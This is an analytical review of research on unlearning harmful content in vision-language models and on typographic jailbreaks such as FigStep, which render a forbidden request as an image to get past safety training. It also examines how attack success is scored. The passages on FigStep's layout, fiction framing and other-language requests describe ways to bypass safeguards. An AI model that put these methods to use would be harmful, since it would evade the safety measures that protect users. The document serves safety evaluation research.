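# Recovering unlearned knowledge from vision-language models by showing text as an image

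## What does unlearning change in a model that reads both text and images?

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain content, without retraining it from scratch. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who wanted to delete data from much simpler statistical models. Developers now apply it to large language models and to vision-language models (VLMs), which join a language model to an image encoder so that they can answer questions about pictures as well as text.

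A user can type a request to a VLM, which receives it as characters, or upload a picture of the same words, which the model receives as pixels. Most unlearning of VLMs uses only typed text, and it can fail when the same request arrives as an image. Whether this failure is surprising depends on what the training changes and which parts of the model process both kinds of input.

### Why developers unlearn, and why they don't simply retrain

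*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the first works to try unlearning on language models, proposes it for cases where a user withdraws consent to the use of her data, an author wants a company to remove a book from its model, or the model gives harmful answers that it learned from internet text. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for unlearning in models that handle images and sound, whose training data can include sensitive, copyrighted, biased or unsafe material.

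The clean remedy would be to throw out the offending examples and train again. Call those examples the forget set, $D_f$, and the ones on which the model should stay as it was the retain set. An ideal unlearning procedure produces models that nobody could tell from models trained without $D_f$. Sarwar and colleagues make this exact with a pair of inequalities. With $P_{retrain}(R)$ for the probability that retraining ends in an outcome $R$, and $P_{unlearn}(R)$ for the probability that unlearning does, one of them is

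$$P_{retrain}(R)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P_{unlearn}(R)+\delta$$

and the other has the two probabilities swapped. $R$ is any outcome one might check for, in the model's weights or in its answers. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the closer unlearning comes to retraining, and at zero the two match exactly.

Retraining a large model means repeating the whole training run after every request. Yao and colleagues rule this out as too expensive, and they note that without a retrained model, researchers have nothing to compare the unlearned one with. In practice, researchers therefore test unlearning by asking the model questions and checking its answers, which is a much weaker check than the inequalities require.

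The ideal result of unlearning is harder to define for hazardous content. A model could learn to pick locks from a burglars' forum, but also from a locksmith's manual that no one would think to delete. Yao and colleagues therefore let the forget set represent a general concept such as harmfulness, and its examples need not come from the training data. They require only that the model's output on a forget-set prompt differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, while its output on normal prompts stays close to what it was before unlearning.

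### The loss, term by term

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on answers that the model should stop giving.

On its own this works badly. When Yao and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, the loss on the harmful examples had climbed above 60 after about 200 batches, and the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches those stopped, but by then the model was also producing nonsense in reply to perfectly normal questions. Hence the extra terms. Balaji and colleagues, whose experiments supply most of the direct evidence on rendered text, minimise

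$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x_h,y_h)\;+\;1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x_h,y_r)\;+\;1\cdot D_{KL}(p_{ref}\,\|\,p_\theta;\,x_n)$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful prompt, $y_h$ its harmful answer, $y_r$ a fixed refusal and $x_n$ a benign prompt. For unlearning on typed text, the harmful pairs are 1,500 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of risky prompts with responses, and the benign prompts are 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The weights 0.5, 1 and 1 come from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, who had used the same kind of loss on VLMs two years before.

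As a harmless example, suppose a family wants a model to forget the recipe for Aunt Rosa's plum cake. The forget set contains the question "What goes into Aunt Rosa's plum cake?" and the answer "Plums, rye flour and cardamom".

The ascent term lowers the probability of each token in that answer. If the model gives "rye" a probability of 50%, the loss at that position is 0.69. At 1% the loss is 4.6, and it has no upper limit. The push also gets stronger as the word becomes less likely, because the gradient on the word's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. The term doesn't specify what should replace "rye", which is consistent with the gibberish that Yao and colleagues got.

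The refusal term trains the model to give a stock replacement answer to the same question, such as "I cannot assist with this" in Chakraborty and colleagues' case. This is normal training that raises the probability of the chosen sentence, so the updates shrink once the model reliably produces it.

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, is computed on the benign examples. For each next word, it compares the model in training ($p_\theta$) with a frozen copy of the original ($p_{ref}$) by summing $p_{ref}\log(p_{ref}/p_\theta)$ over the vocabulary. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they differ, as they would if the copy gave "Lima" 95% as the capital of Peru and the model now gives it 60%. Because it measures only agreement with the original, the penalty would also preserve the original's mistakes, such as a wrong capital.

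A model retrained without Aunt Rosa's recipe would guess at butter and sugar, or reply that it didn't know. The refusal term instead trains the model to refuse questions about this cake while still answering questions about others, which requires it to recognise which cake a question is about. The ascent term may well damage the stored recipe, but a model that kept the recipe intact and never gave it in reply to a typed question could still score well on all three terms.

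Chakraborty and colleagues say they chose a refusal because it keeps the response meaningful and because some evaluation tools rely on such outputs. Yao and colleagues had instead matched harmful prompts with random, unrelated answers. Balaji and colleagues describe the loss that way in their background section, but their equation uses the fixed refusal. Chakraborty and colleagues also expect the combination to change the model more deeply than refusal training alone. They hypothesise that the ascent term weakens the model's tendency to give the harmful answer, so that it generalises instead of memorising a reply to each prompt. This is plausible, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

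The training also touches less of the model than one might think. Balaji and colleagues use LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and learns small added matrices. Where the original computes with a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model computes with

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

and only $A$ and $B$ change. With rank $r=32$ and $\alpha=16$, as in their runs, the factor in front is one half. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries and the two added matrices together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Training lasts 1,000 steps of two examples each. In the experiments with typed text the added matrices sit in the language model only, so the image encoder and everything between it and the language model stay exactly as they were.

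The original weights therefore remain unchanged, and removing the adapters restores the old model. Any forgetting has to come from a fairly small correction added to those weights. But the fact that the old weights remain doesn't establish what the model can still produce with the adapters in place.

### One question, two routes

Take the question "How do bees make honey?" and give it to LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open VLM, first typed and then rendered.

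A short typed question goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into perhaps six tokens. A table maps each token to its embedding, a long list of numbers. The six embeddings go into the language model, which writes the answer one token at a time.

When the question is shown as an image, the model receives a white square with black letters on it. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that its developers raised the resolution from 224 to make details visible to the language model. The image encoder is CLIP, an existing model trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which gives the 576 lists described in *Imp* (2024). Many patches are blank, and others contain part of a letter. A small network then converts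 each list to the length of a word embedding, and all 576 go into the language model with the embeddings of the user's typed text, such as a request to answer the question shown.

Chakraborty and colleagues put the whole path in one line, with $x_I$ for the image and $e_T$ for the embeddings of the typed words:

$$e_I=\mathcal{V}(x_I),\qquad e_{IT}=\mathcal{P}(e_I),\qquad y=\mathcal{L}(e_T,e_{IT})$$

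$\mathcal{V}$ is the image encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ is the fusion module (the part that passes image features to the language model) and $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model. When the question about bees is shown as an image, the language model has to infer it from several hundred vectors, none of which is the word "bees". No component transcribes the letters into the six tokens that the language model would receive if the question were typed.

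Unlearning on typed text might carry over to images because both are processed by the same language model, $\mathcal{L}$. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a change made there should therefore cover all inputs. But unlearning on typed text involves no images, so the added matrices are trained only on vectors from typed text. Whether the correction also works on vectors from an image depends on how similar the two kinds of vector are by the time they reach the adapted layers, and the training does nothing to make them similar.

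That likeness comes from how the VLM was built. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the first stage of LLaVA's training freezes the image encoder and the language model, and trains only the small network between them on captioned pictures. The network learns to produce vectors from which the language model can reconstruct the caption, so it learns to convey what is in the picture, and nothing in this stage teaches it to refuse.

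### Three ways to join an image encoder to a language model

Balaji and colleagues ran their experiments on three models that differ in the fusion module.

LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest connector, a two-layer projector. It converts the features of each of the 576 image patches separately and passes them all to the language model, which processes them like words in the prompt.

InstructBLIP compresses images more heavily. A component called a Q-Former, which holds 32 learned query vectors, connects its image encoder to its language model. For each query, cross-attention weights the features of every image patch by their relevance and combines them into one vector. The Q-Former therefore reduces every image, including a rendered sentence, to 32 vectors, and presumably discards a fair amount of information about fonts and spacing.

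IDEFICS feeds image features into the language model through extra cross-attention layers, inserted at intervals throughout the model, instead of putting the image in the prompt. At each of these layers, the model can use the image features again as it processes the text, and a learned gate controls how much they contribute. This makes it hard to tell where the fusion module ends and the language model begins, which matters if one wants to unlearn in one of them and leave the other unchanged.

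All three language models belong to the LLaMA family, which Balaji and colleagues say isolates fusion as the primary architectural variable. Fusion may be the primary difference, but the three also have different image encoders. IDEFICS's language model has 9 billion parameters, while the other two have 7 billion. LLaVA-1.5's developers trained its language model further on image tasks, while InstructBLIP's left theirs frozen. With only one model per design, a difference in their results could come from any of these.

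### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack tries to get a response by putting the words of a request into an image. The best-known recipe is *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), and both Balaji and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues use its images. *FigStep* rewrites a forbidden question as the heading of a list and prints it in black on a white square of 760 by 760 pixels, in FreeMono Bold at size 80. Below the heading are the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with nothing after them. A neutral typed message sent with the picture asks the model to fill in the empty items and doesn't mention the subject. When the image is shrunk to LLaVA-1.5's 336 pixels, a line of this type is roughly 35 pixels high, or two to three patches, which is still large enough to read.

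Gong and colleagues asked six open VLMs 500 harmful questions on ten topics, trying each question up to five times, and read the responses themselves. They counted an attack as successful if any try produced a prohibited answer. On average, typed questions succeeded 44.8% of the time and FigStep succeeded 82.5% of the time.

The gap is real but somewhat overstated. One of the six models, CogVLM, gave prohibited answers to only 8.2% of the typed questions, but Gong and colleagues noticed that it mostly wasn't refusing. It handles questions without a picture poorly and tended to reply that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for typed questions and 81.6% for questions shown as images. The method also changes the wording of the request, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the image.

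None of these models had undergone unlearning. FigStep got around the safety training that their language models had received on text before anyone attached an image encoder. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that image embeddings line up with text embeddings in meaning but not in safety, so the model understands the picture well enough to answer it, but its refusal training never included pictures. Unlearning on typed text also leaves out images, so FigStep is an obvious attack to try on an unlearned model.

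### How the experiments count a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that count as successful, so it depends on the rule for counting success. Gong and colleagues used human readers and five tries per prompt to get FigStep's 82.5%. Balaji and colleagues use two automatic rules, so their percentages are not comparable with that figure.

Their first rule looks for stock phrases. They list 28, among them "I cannot", "I apologize" and "as an AI", and treat a response $r_i$ as a refusal if any one of them occurs in it. The non-refusal score is the share of responses without a match:

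$$ASR_{TS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}_{refuse}(r_i)\bigr)$$

The other rule hands each response to LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters that can also look at the image in question. It sorts responses by a standard list of hazards and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. The classifier score is the share it calls unsafe:

$$ASR_{LG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}_{unsafe}(r_i)$$

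These can come out far apart on the same responses, and it is easy to see why.

| Response to a harmful prompt | Non-refusal score | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot assist with this" | failure | failure |
| "I don't know", over and over | success | failure |
| A full harmful answer | success | success, if the classifier spots it |
| A full harmful answer with a remark that the act is illegal | failure | success, if the classifier spots it |

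Balaji and colleagues found the looping "I don't know" in LLaVA-1.5's output after unlearning. It doesn't help an attacker, but it counts as a successful attack because it contains none of the 28 refusal phrases. The last row follows from their list, which includes single words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so a model that gives the whole answer and adds a warning with one of these words counts as having refused. The non-refusal score can therefore err in both directions. The classifier score depends on how well LlamaGuard recognises harm, and it may miss a vague or half-finished answer.

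The non-refusal score also has a problem when it measures this kind of unlearning. The refusal term trains the model to give a refusal, and the score checks whether it gave one. If the stock refusal is Chakraborty and colleagues' "I cannot assist with this", it contains two of the phrases on the score's list. A model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score as long as it kept giving that sentence.

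### Shallow unlearning

Unlearning is shallow when it suppresses content for some forms of input but the model can still produce it for others. It is like a library trying to get rid of a book by removing its card from the title catalogue, while leaving the book on the shelf and its card in the author catalogue. A reader who searches by title will conclude that the library doesn't own the book, but anyone can still find it by author.

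Typed prompts are only one way to reach what a model knows. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may stop naming a forgotten person or thing when asked directly, yet keep associations that a different question can bring out. Testing with the usual prompts then overstates how much the model has forgotten, and they conclude that current methods "often hide rather than fully remove target knowledge".

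"Unlearning" here describes a change in a model's behaviour. If a model no longer answers a question in text but answers it when the text is shown as an image, it could still reach the content, provided it didn't guess the answer or read it off the image. A failure to answer is weaker evidence that the content is gone, because a model that fails with both text and images may still contain it.

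## Does unlearning done on typed text also work on images of text?

In 2024, unlearning done on typed text appeared to work on images of text too. That November, Chakraborty and colleagues published *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* and answered with a fairly confident yes. They argued that all inputs to a VLM end up in its language model, so developers who unlearn there needn't worry about how a request arrives. They also had a practical reason to hope this was true, because large collections of typed harmful requests already existed. Pairing harmful requests with images takes a lot of human effort, and each further kind of input, such as audio or video, would need its own collection.

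### The argument from the shared language model

The same weights process typed words and image features, and the model always answers in text. The ascent term acts on the tokens of a harmful answer, which are the same whether the question was typed or shown as an image.

A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely. Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains the model only to give a refusal, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that such a model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. The ascent term in unlearning trains on the harmful answer itself. They found that an unlearned model would often begin to comply with a request and then switch to a refusal mid-answer.

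Typed unlearning may reach an image of text because the model can transcribe the image in its answer, even though no component of LLaVA-1.5 does so beforehand. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave their unlearned LLaVA-1.5 a FigStep image about forged identity papers, it first wrote out the heading, then called the process unethical and illegal, and declined. By the time it declined, the topic was in text as well as in the image, and the words it had written were fed back through the same embedding table as a typed question.

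One response isn't enough to show that this is the usual route. If it is, whether unlearning carries over to images of text should depend on whether the model restates the request and whether the restated words resemble the typed examples used for unlearning. The shared language model would make carry-over possible but not guaranteed.

### What the 2024 experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues added LoRA matrices only to the language model and left the image encoder and projector unchanged. They used typed prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF for unlearning, then tested the model on two sets of attacks that include images. Jailbreak in Pieces splits a harmful request between a picture, for instance of weapons or drugs, and a vaguer typed instruction about "the objects in the image". miniJailBreakV is a small sample from a larger collection drawn from eight sources, some similar to FigStep.

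They also trained three models on images with text, to see whether the extra data would help. One went through unlearning on FigStep's images. The other two went through ordinary fine-tuning towards a refusal, one on FigStep and one on the more varied JailBreakV collection. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, with success rates in percent:

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, classifier score | miniJailBreakV, classifier score | FigStep, human judges | Training time (hours) |
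|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69 | 37.5 | 53.84 | – |
| Unlearning on typed text | 7.52 | 1.79 | 5.7 | 2.21 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.47 | 21.03 | 4.61 | 14.71 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep images | 61.11 | 38.22 | 30.76 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV images | 7.86 | 6.79 | 16.53 | 14.26 |

Unlearning on typed text cut attack success by about nine tenths on Jailbreak in Pieces and by even more on miniJailBreakV. Results were similar for LLaVA-1.6, which has a different language model, with classifier scores falling from 54.86% to 2.08% and from 40.72% to 1.57%.

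Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images brings no added benefit and can take about six times the compute. Their runs support the compute claim, since unlearning with images took 6.7 times as long, probably in large part because every image adds 576 vectors to the input. The evidence on benefit is weaker, because their comparison changes both the format of the data and the range of requests it covers. PKU-SafeRLHF, the typed dataset, covers a wide range of harmful requests, while FigStep has only 500 images in a single style. They say this poor coverage may explain why unlearning with images did worse. The last row of the table supports that explanation, since fine-tuning on a varied set of images did almost as well on Jailbreak in Pieces as typed unlearning did. They didn't try unlearning on that varied set, so their results show that broad typed data works better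 than narrow image data, but not that images add nothing.

Only the FigStep column tests rendered text specifically. Three volunteers judged the responses without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed closely. Each judged 252 responses, or about 17 per model on each test set if they were spread evenly over the five models and three test sets. The fall from 53.84% to 5.7% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 5.7% and 4.61% is too small to be meaningful at this sample size. The model that scored 4.61% was also trained on the images used to test it, because Chakraborty and colleagues didn't split FigStep into training and test sets.

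### Had the typed text already given the request away?

Hu, Liu and colleagues objected to this whole line of evidence in *VLSBench*, also from November 2024. They found it odd that training without images worked as well as training with them, and suspected the tests were the reason. In many of these tests, they argue, the typed part of the prompt already reveals what is harmful about the image. A model can then refuse without using the image, so the test again measures only whether unlearning done on typed text works on typed text.

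To check this, they gave the prompts to a version of LlamaGuard that accepts images, once with the picture and once without it. In their copy of FigStep, the classifier judged 54.8% of the prompts harmful with the picture and 54.4% harmful from the typed text alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four collections they tried, including JailBreakV.

They then built a test in which the typed question is innocuous and only the picture makes it dangerous. Without further training, LLaVA-1.5 responded safely to 6.6% of these pairs. Fine-tuning on typed text raised this to 14.0%, and fine-tuning on images with text raised it to 21.3%. Training on preferences between answers to such pairs raised it to 27.0%. Including images in training therefore did help once the typed text no longer revealed the danger. However, this was fine-tuning rather than unlearning, and the pictures mostly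 show scenes and objects, not writing.

The leak weakens the earlier result on miniJailBreakV, which comes from a collection with this problem. It matters less for the FigStep test by Chakraborty and colleagues, since in the example they print, the typed message says only that the image shows a list with empty items. Hu and colleagues reran typed unlearning, but they tested it on a version of FigStep that repeats the image's words in the typed question, so their result adds little. LLaVA-1.5's safe responses rose from 50.61% to 91.79% in that test. The second number is identical to the one beside it for part of JailBreakV, so it may also be a copying error.

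### Three models and 500 images

Balaji and colleagues ran a larger test of rendered text in 2026. They unlearned 1,500 typed examples in the language models of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, using the loss described earlier. Then they tested each model on 750 typed prompts that it hadn't trained on and on FigStep's 500 images. In percent, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Test | Non-refusal score | Classifier score |
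|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Typed | 58.0 → 2.0 | 10.7 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep | 85.6 → 0.9 | 33.8 → 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Typed | 88.7 → 7.4 | 22.5 → 1.1 |
| InstructBLIP | FigStep | 96.6 → 4.4 | 12.4 → 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | Typed | 87.5 → 4.1 | 32.8 → 0.3 |
| IDEFICS | FigStep | 92.6 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

Unlearning on typed text carried over to rendered text in all three models, as long as the text came in FigStep's one style. The same models did much worse on 90 images with more varied requests. Balaji and colleagues take the FigStep result as strong transfer from text to vision, which typographic attacks then undo. That makes it sound as if the models first resisted pictures of things and later failed on pictures of words, but FigStep is itself a typographic attack, and all its images show rendered text.

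For LLaVA-1.5, the result holds under both scoring rules. InstructBLIP's classifier score started lower, at 12.4%, but that was high enough to show a drop, and the score did fall. IDEFICS's classifier score on FigStep was only 0.3% before any unlearning, or one or two responses in 500, so a drop to zero can't show whether unlearning on typed text carried over to images. IDEFICS probably understood little of the FigStep images and wrote something harmless or irrelevant. It is less likely that LlamaGuard failed to recognise harm in the model's responses, because it flagged 32.8% of those to typed prompts.

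Oddly, unlearning also worked better on the images than on typed text, even though the training used only typed text. LLaVA-1.5 retained 3.4% of its pre-unlearning non-refusal score on typed prompts and 1.1% on FigStep images. InstructBLIP retained 8.3% and 4.6%, and IDEFICS 4.7% and 0%. If the effect on typed text had carried over to images only in a weakened form, the models should have retained more of their score on images.

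The test prompts may account for this. FigStep's headings are blunt and all alike, whereas the typed prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF vary more, and some are probably harder to recognise as harmful. The models may instead have begun to refuse FigStep images for some reason other than the subject of the request.

### Facts carry over less well

Unlearning done on typed text carried over only partly to photographs in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), even though the same language model handles both. The study used 250 real people, places and other entities. It asked each question in two forms, once with the entity's name typed out and once with a photograph in place of the name. Negative preference optimisation, which, like gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the correct answer, caused the most forgetting. After typed unlearning with this method,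 the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open VLM, fell from 85.1% to 49.8% on typed questions but only from 82.6% to 71.0% on questions with a photograph. Training the model to refuse left a similar gap, with accuracy of 52.9% on typed questions and 72.6% on questions with a photograph.

An earlier test had more mixed results. In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn invented personal profiles. Unlearning with typed text removed more when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, but unlearning with images worked better on multiple-choice questions that came with a picture.

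Photographs are a harder case than rendered text because the model has to recognise a face, whereas a rendered question contains the person's name. Although each of these models uses the same language model for text and images, most of the forgetting in Qwen3-VL-8B did not carry over to photographs. Unlearning may carry over better for harmful requests because they form a broad class that a model can learn to refuse as a whole, though this leaves open how broad the refusal has become.

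### Would a model that refuses too much get the same scores?

A model that refused every image, however harmless the question, would score zero on FigStep under both rules. The IDEFICS results give some reason to worry about this. Before unlearning, nearly all of its responses to FigStep lacked a refusal phrase, yet LlamaGuard classified almost none of them as unsafe. After unlearning, every response contained a refusal phrase. If LlamaGuard was right, unlearning mostly replaced harmless responses with refusals.

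To check that the models remained useful, Balaji and colleagues asked them typed questions from TruthfulQA. Of its 817 questions, 617 were used for training, leaving 200 for the test. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 10.5% (21 questions) to 8.5% (17), InstructBLIP's stayed at 3.0% (six), and IDEFICS's rose from 3.5% (seven) to 4.5% (nine). Differences of two to four questions could easily be due to chance.

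Balaji and colleagues describe usefulness as largely preserved, though they acknowledge the low starting accuracy. But a score this low could stay the same even if a model began refusing most questions. InstructBLIP got 194 questions wrong before unlearning, and if it had then refused all 194, its score would still be 3.0%. The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy, because it counts a correct answer as wrong unless the response matches or contains the reference answer. The test also favours the unlearned models, because the KL penalty had trained them to keep their old behaviour on 617 questions from the same collection. The remaining correct answers suggest, at most, that the models didn't refuse every typed question, and because the test used only typed text, they provide no evidence about images.

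Typed unlearning did not make Chakraborty and colleagues' models refuse all images. On VQA-v2, which asks ordinary questions about ordinary photographs, LLaVA-1.5 got 68.17% right before typed unlearning and 68.54% after it, and LLaVA-1.6 went from 75.65% to 75.54%. A model that refused whenever it received an image would have scored far lower. Balaji and colleagues used the same loss weights, LoRA rank and number of steps, so their LLaVA-1.5 probably doesn't refuse all images either. Typed unlearning may still make a model less useful. When Hu and colleagues repeated it on LLaVA-1.5, the model's two scores on MME, a general test of image understanding, fell from 355 to 278 and from 1,511 to 1,471.

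Balaji and colleagues' models also do not refuse all rendered text, since more than half of the responses to their varied images contained no refusal phrase. The models might still refuse anything in FigStep's layout. LLaVA-1.5's reply about forged papers is evidence against this, because the model restated the subject and called it illegal before declining, but that is a single reply from the earlier experiments.

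The fall from 85.6% to 0.9% shows that LLaVA-1.5 stopped complying with FigStep images, but not how much of that depended on what the images asked for. A simple control would settle this by printing harmless headings, such as "Ways to keep a fern alive", in the same layout, sending them with the same typed message, and counting the refusals. Neither group reports such a test.

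## What happens when the requests in the images are varied?

FigStep's images all share one layout, so a low score on them is weak evidence of how a model responds to other pictures of text. Balaji and colleagues therefore made a second set of images, 90 by their count, that present harmful requests in 11 ways, including as fiction and in another language.

### A test with no new training

Balaji and colleagues reused the three models they had put through unlearning on typed text. The models were the same in both tests, so the difference in scores must come from their inputs.

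They made new images because a second test in FigStep's style would only have repeated the first, and because they wanted requests on the topics that the unlearning examples had covered. A model could answer a question on some other topic even if the unlearning had worked.

The attacker in this test is weak. A company uses unlearning to remove harmful content from a VLM and then offers the model as an online service. The attacker can send the model images and read its replies, but can't see or change its weights, and needs no special software. The attack succeeds if the model gives even one harmful answer on a forbidden topic.

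These are the results after unlearning, in percent, next to the same models' results on FigStep:

| Model | Varied images, non-refusal score | Varied images, classifier score | FigStep, non-refusal score | FigStep, classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2 | 16.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7 | 19.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 64.4 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In their introduction, Balaji and colleagues write that attackers "recover up to 58–69% of the harmful behaviors that were previously suppressed". These are the lowest and highest non-refusal scores, rounded, and they can include responses with nothing harmful in them. Measured by the classifier, the range is 16% to 39%. Their later claim that typographic attacks recover the majority of unlearned behaviours also depends on the non-refusal score, since the classifier flagged fewer than half of each model's responses.

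The choice of score changes which model looks worst. LLaVA-1.5 has the highest non-refusal score but the lowest classifier score, while IDEFICS has by far the highest classifier score.

Both scores are calculated per image, not per topic, so a classifier score of 16.3% could mean that the attack works often on a few topics or occasionally on many. The difference matters because an attacker who fails with one image can try the same topic again in another style. Balaji and colleagues don't report how many topics had at least one success.

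### 90 images or 104?

The scores don't fit the stated number of images, 90. LLaVA-1.5's score is given as 69.2%, but 62 responses without a refusal phrase would give 68.9%, and 63 would give 70.0%.

The table of results for this test has 16 percentages above zero, including those for models that went through a repaired form of unlearning. Only one, IDEFICS's 64.4%, is possible with 90 images. With 104 images, 15 of the 16 are possible. For example, 72 responses without a refusal phrase give 69.2%, and 17 unsafe responses give 16.3%. The exception is 42.9%, for InstructBLIP after the repaired unlearning. Only about a tenth of all percentages with one decimal place are possible with 104 images, so 15 matches out of 16 are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

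Perhaps the set grew by 14 images and the text still has the old number. Balaji and colleagues mention no second count, and a few of their other percentages have the same problem. On FigStep, LLaVA-1.5's 0.9% and IDEFICS's 0.3% would be 4.5 and 1.5 responses out of 500, so some scores may be averages over several runs or may leave out some responses. Anyone with access to the code repository they describe could count the varied images in it.

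The discrepancy has little effect on the main result. If there were 104 images, the 95% confidence intervals for the classifier scores are roughly 10–25% for LLaVA-1.5, 13–28% for InstructBLIP and 31–49% for IDEFICS. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because several images share a topic and so are not independent. But even 10% is far above 0.4%, the worst classifier score on FigStep.

### How the non-refusal score errs

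The non-refusal score counts other useless responses besides the looping "I don't know" as successful attacks. Balaji and colleagues print one in which LLaVA-1.5 echoes the question seven times, and another in which it writes a dozen times that it isn't sure it understands. All three examples come from a model that had gone through the repaired form of unlearning and was answering typed questions.

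Phrase lists also miss some real refusals. Chakraborty and colleagues report that theirs missed "This is an unlawful task". The list used by Balaji and colleagues would probably miss it too, since the phrases they print include "illegal" but not "unlawful". Those phrases are all in English, so if a model refused a Spanish request with "Lo siento, no puedo ayudar con eso" ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), the score would count the refusal as a success.

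The share of harmful answers can also be higher than the non-refusal score, because the score leaves out harmful answers that contain a listed word such as "dangerous".

Researchers keep using such lists because they are free and give instant results. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses as its main measure, and used a language model to judge the responses as a check. It also required successful responses to have at least ten characters, which excludes empty replies but not replies that loop.

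### How the classifier errs

A classifier that reads the whole response avoids most of these problems but has others. For example, Balaji and colleagues reproduce an answer to a harmful question that was framed as research for a novel. LlamaGuard 4 classified the answer as safe, but all three human raters judged it unsafe.

Chakraborty and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a classifier marks a harmless response as unsafe. Their unlearned LLaVA-1.5 sometimes read out the heading in an image and then stopped. An earlier version of LlamaGuard called this unsafe, although the response contained only the attacker's own words. LlamaGuard 4 may be better at this, since it marked as safe the response in which LLaVA-1.5 only repeated a harmful question. But that question was typed, and Balaji and colleagues don't say how often LlamaGuard 4 flagged responses that only transcribed the text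 in an image.

The size and even the direction of the errors can depend on the type of request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same attacks on three language models in three ways: by matching phrases, with a classifier trained for the purpose, and with a language model that grades responses against set criteria. For two of the attacks, the success rates over the three models were:

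| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Grading by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request wrapped in a story (DeepInception) | 48–78% | 0% | 30–50% |
| Request in a language with little training data | 92–100% | 50–80% | 0–6% |

The classifier found no successes among the 150 story responses, while the grader found 56. For the unusual languages, the classifier found many times more successes than the grader did. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, nobody can tell from these results which judge was right without human labels. A language model isn't automatically the better judge. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), manual checks showed that widely used grading methods based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by 27% on average.

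The varied images include fiction and other languages, so LlamaGuard 4 may have undercounted harm in some categories and overcounted it in others, which a single score for the whole set would not show.

### What human readers found

Balaji and colleagues asked three university students from outside their research group to rate a sample of responses from their safety tests. The students didn't know which model or test a response came from, or how the automatic methods had scored it. Each student rated 250 responses, including 175 that all three rated. They could label a response safe, unsafe or borderline (a refusal that leaks part of the answer), or skip it. Nonsensical responses counted as safe.

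By majority vote, the raters judged 83 of the 175 shared responses unsafe, 78 safe and 12 borderline, and they skipped two. Unlearning reduced the share of unsafe responses across the whole sample by 36 percentage points, and this figure barely changed whether Balaji and colleagues counted the borderline cases as safe, counted them as unsafe or left them out.

The main text describes the 12 borderline cases as refusals that leak harmful information, which both automatic scores fail to detect. The appendix instead defines them as the responses on which all three raters chose different labels. Some may well be refusals that leak harmful information, but the label means only that the raters disagreed.

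Human labels also make it possible to measure how the automatic scores err. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that get flagged. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains why one number isn't enough: false alarms directly inflate the attack success rate, while recall measures how many of the real successes a judge finds. Balaji and colleagues report these figures:

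| Score | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | 69% | 72% | 79.5% |
| Classifier | 90% | 51% | 81.4% |

LlamaGuard was usually right when it flagged a response, but it missed 49% of the unsafe responses, and 74% of those produced after unlearning.

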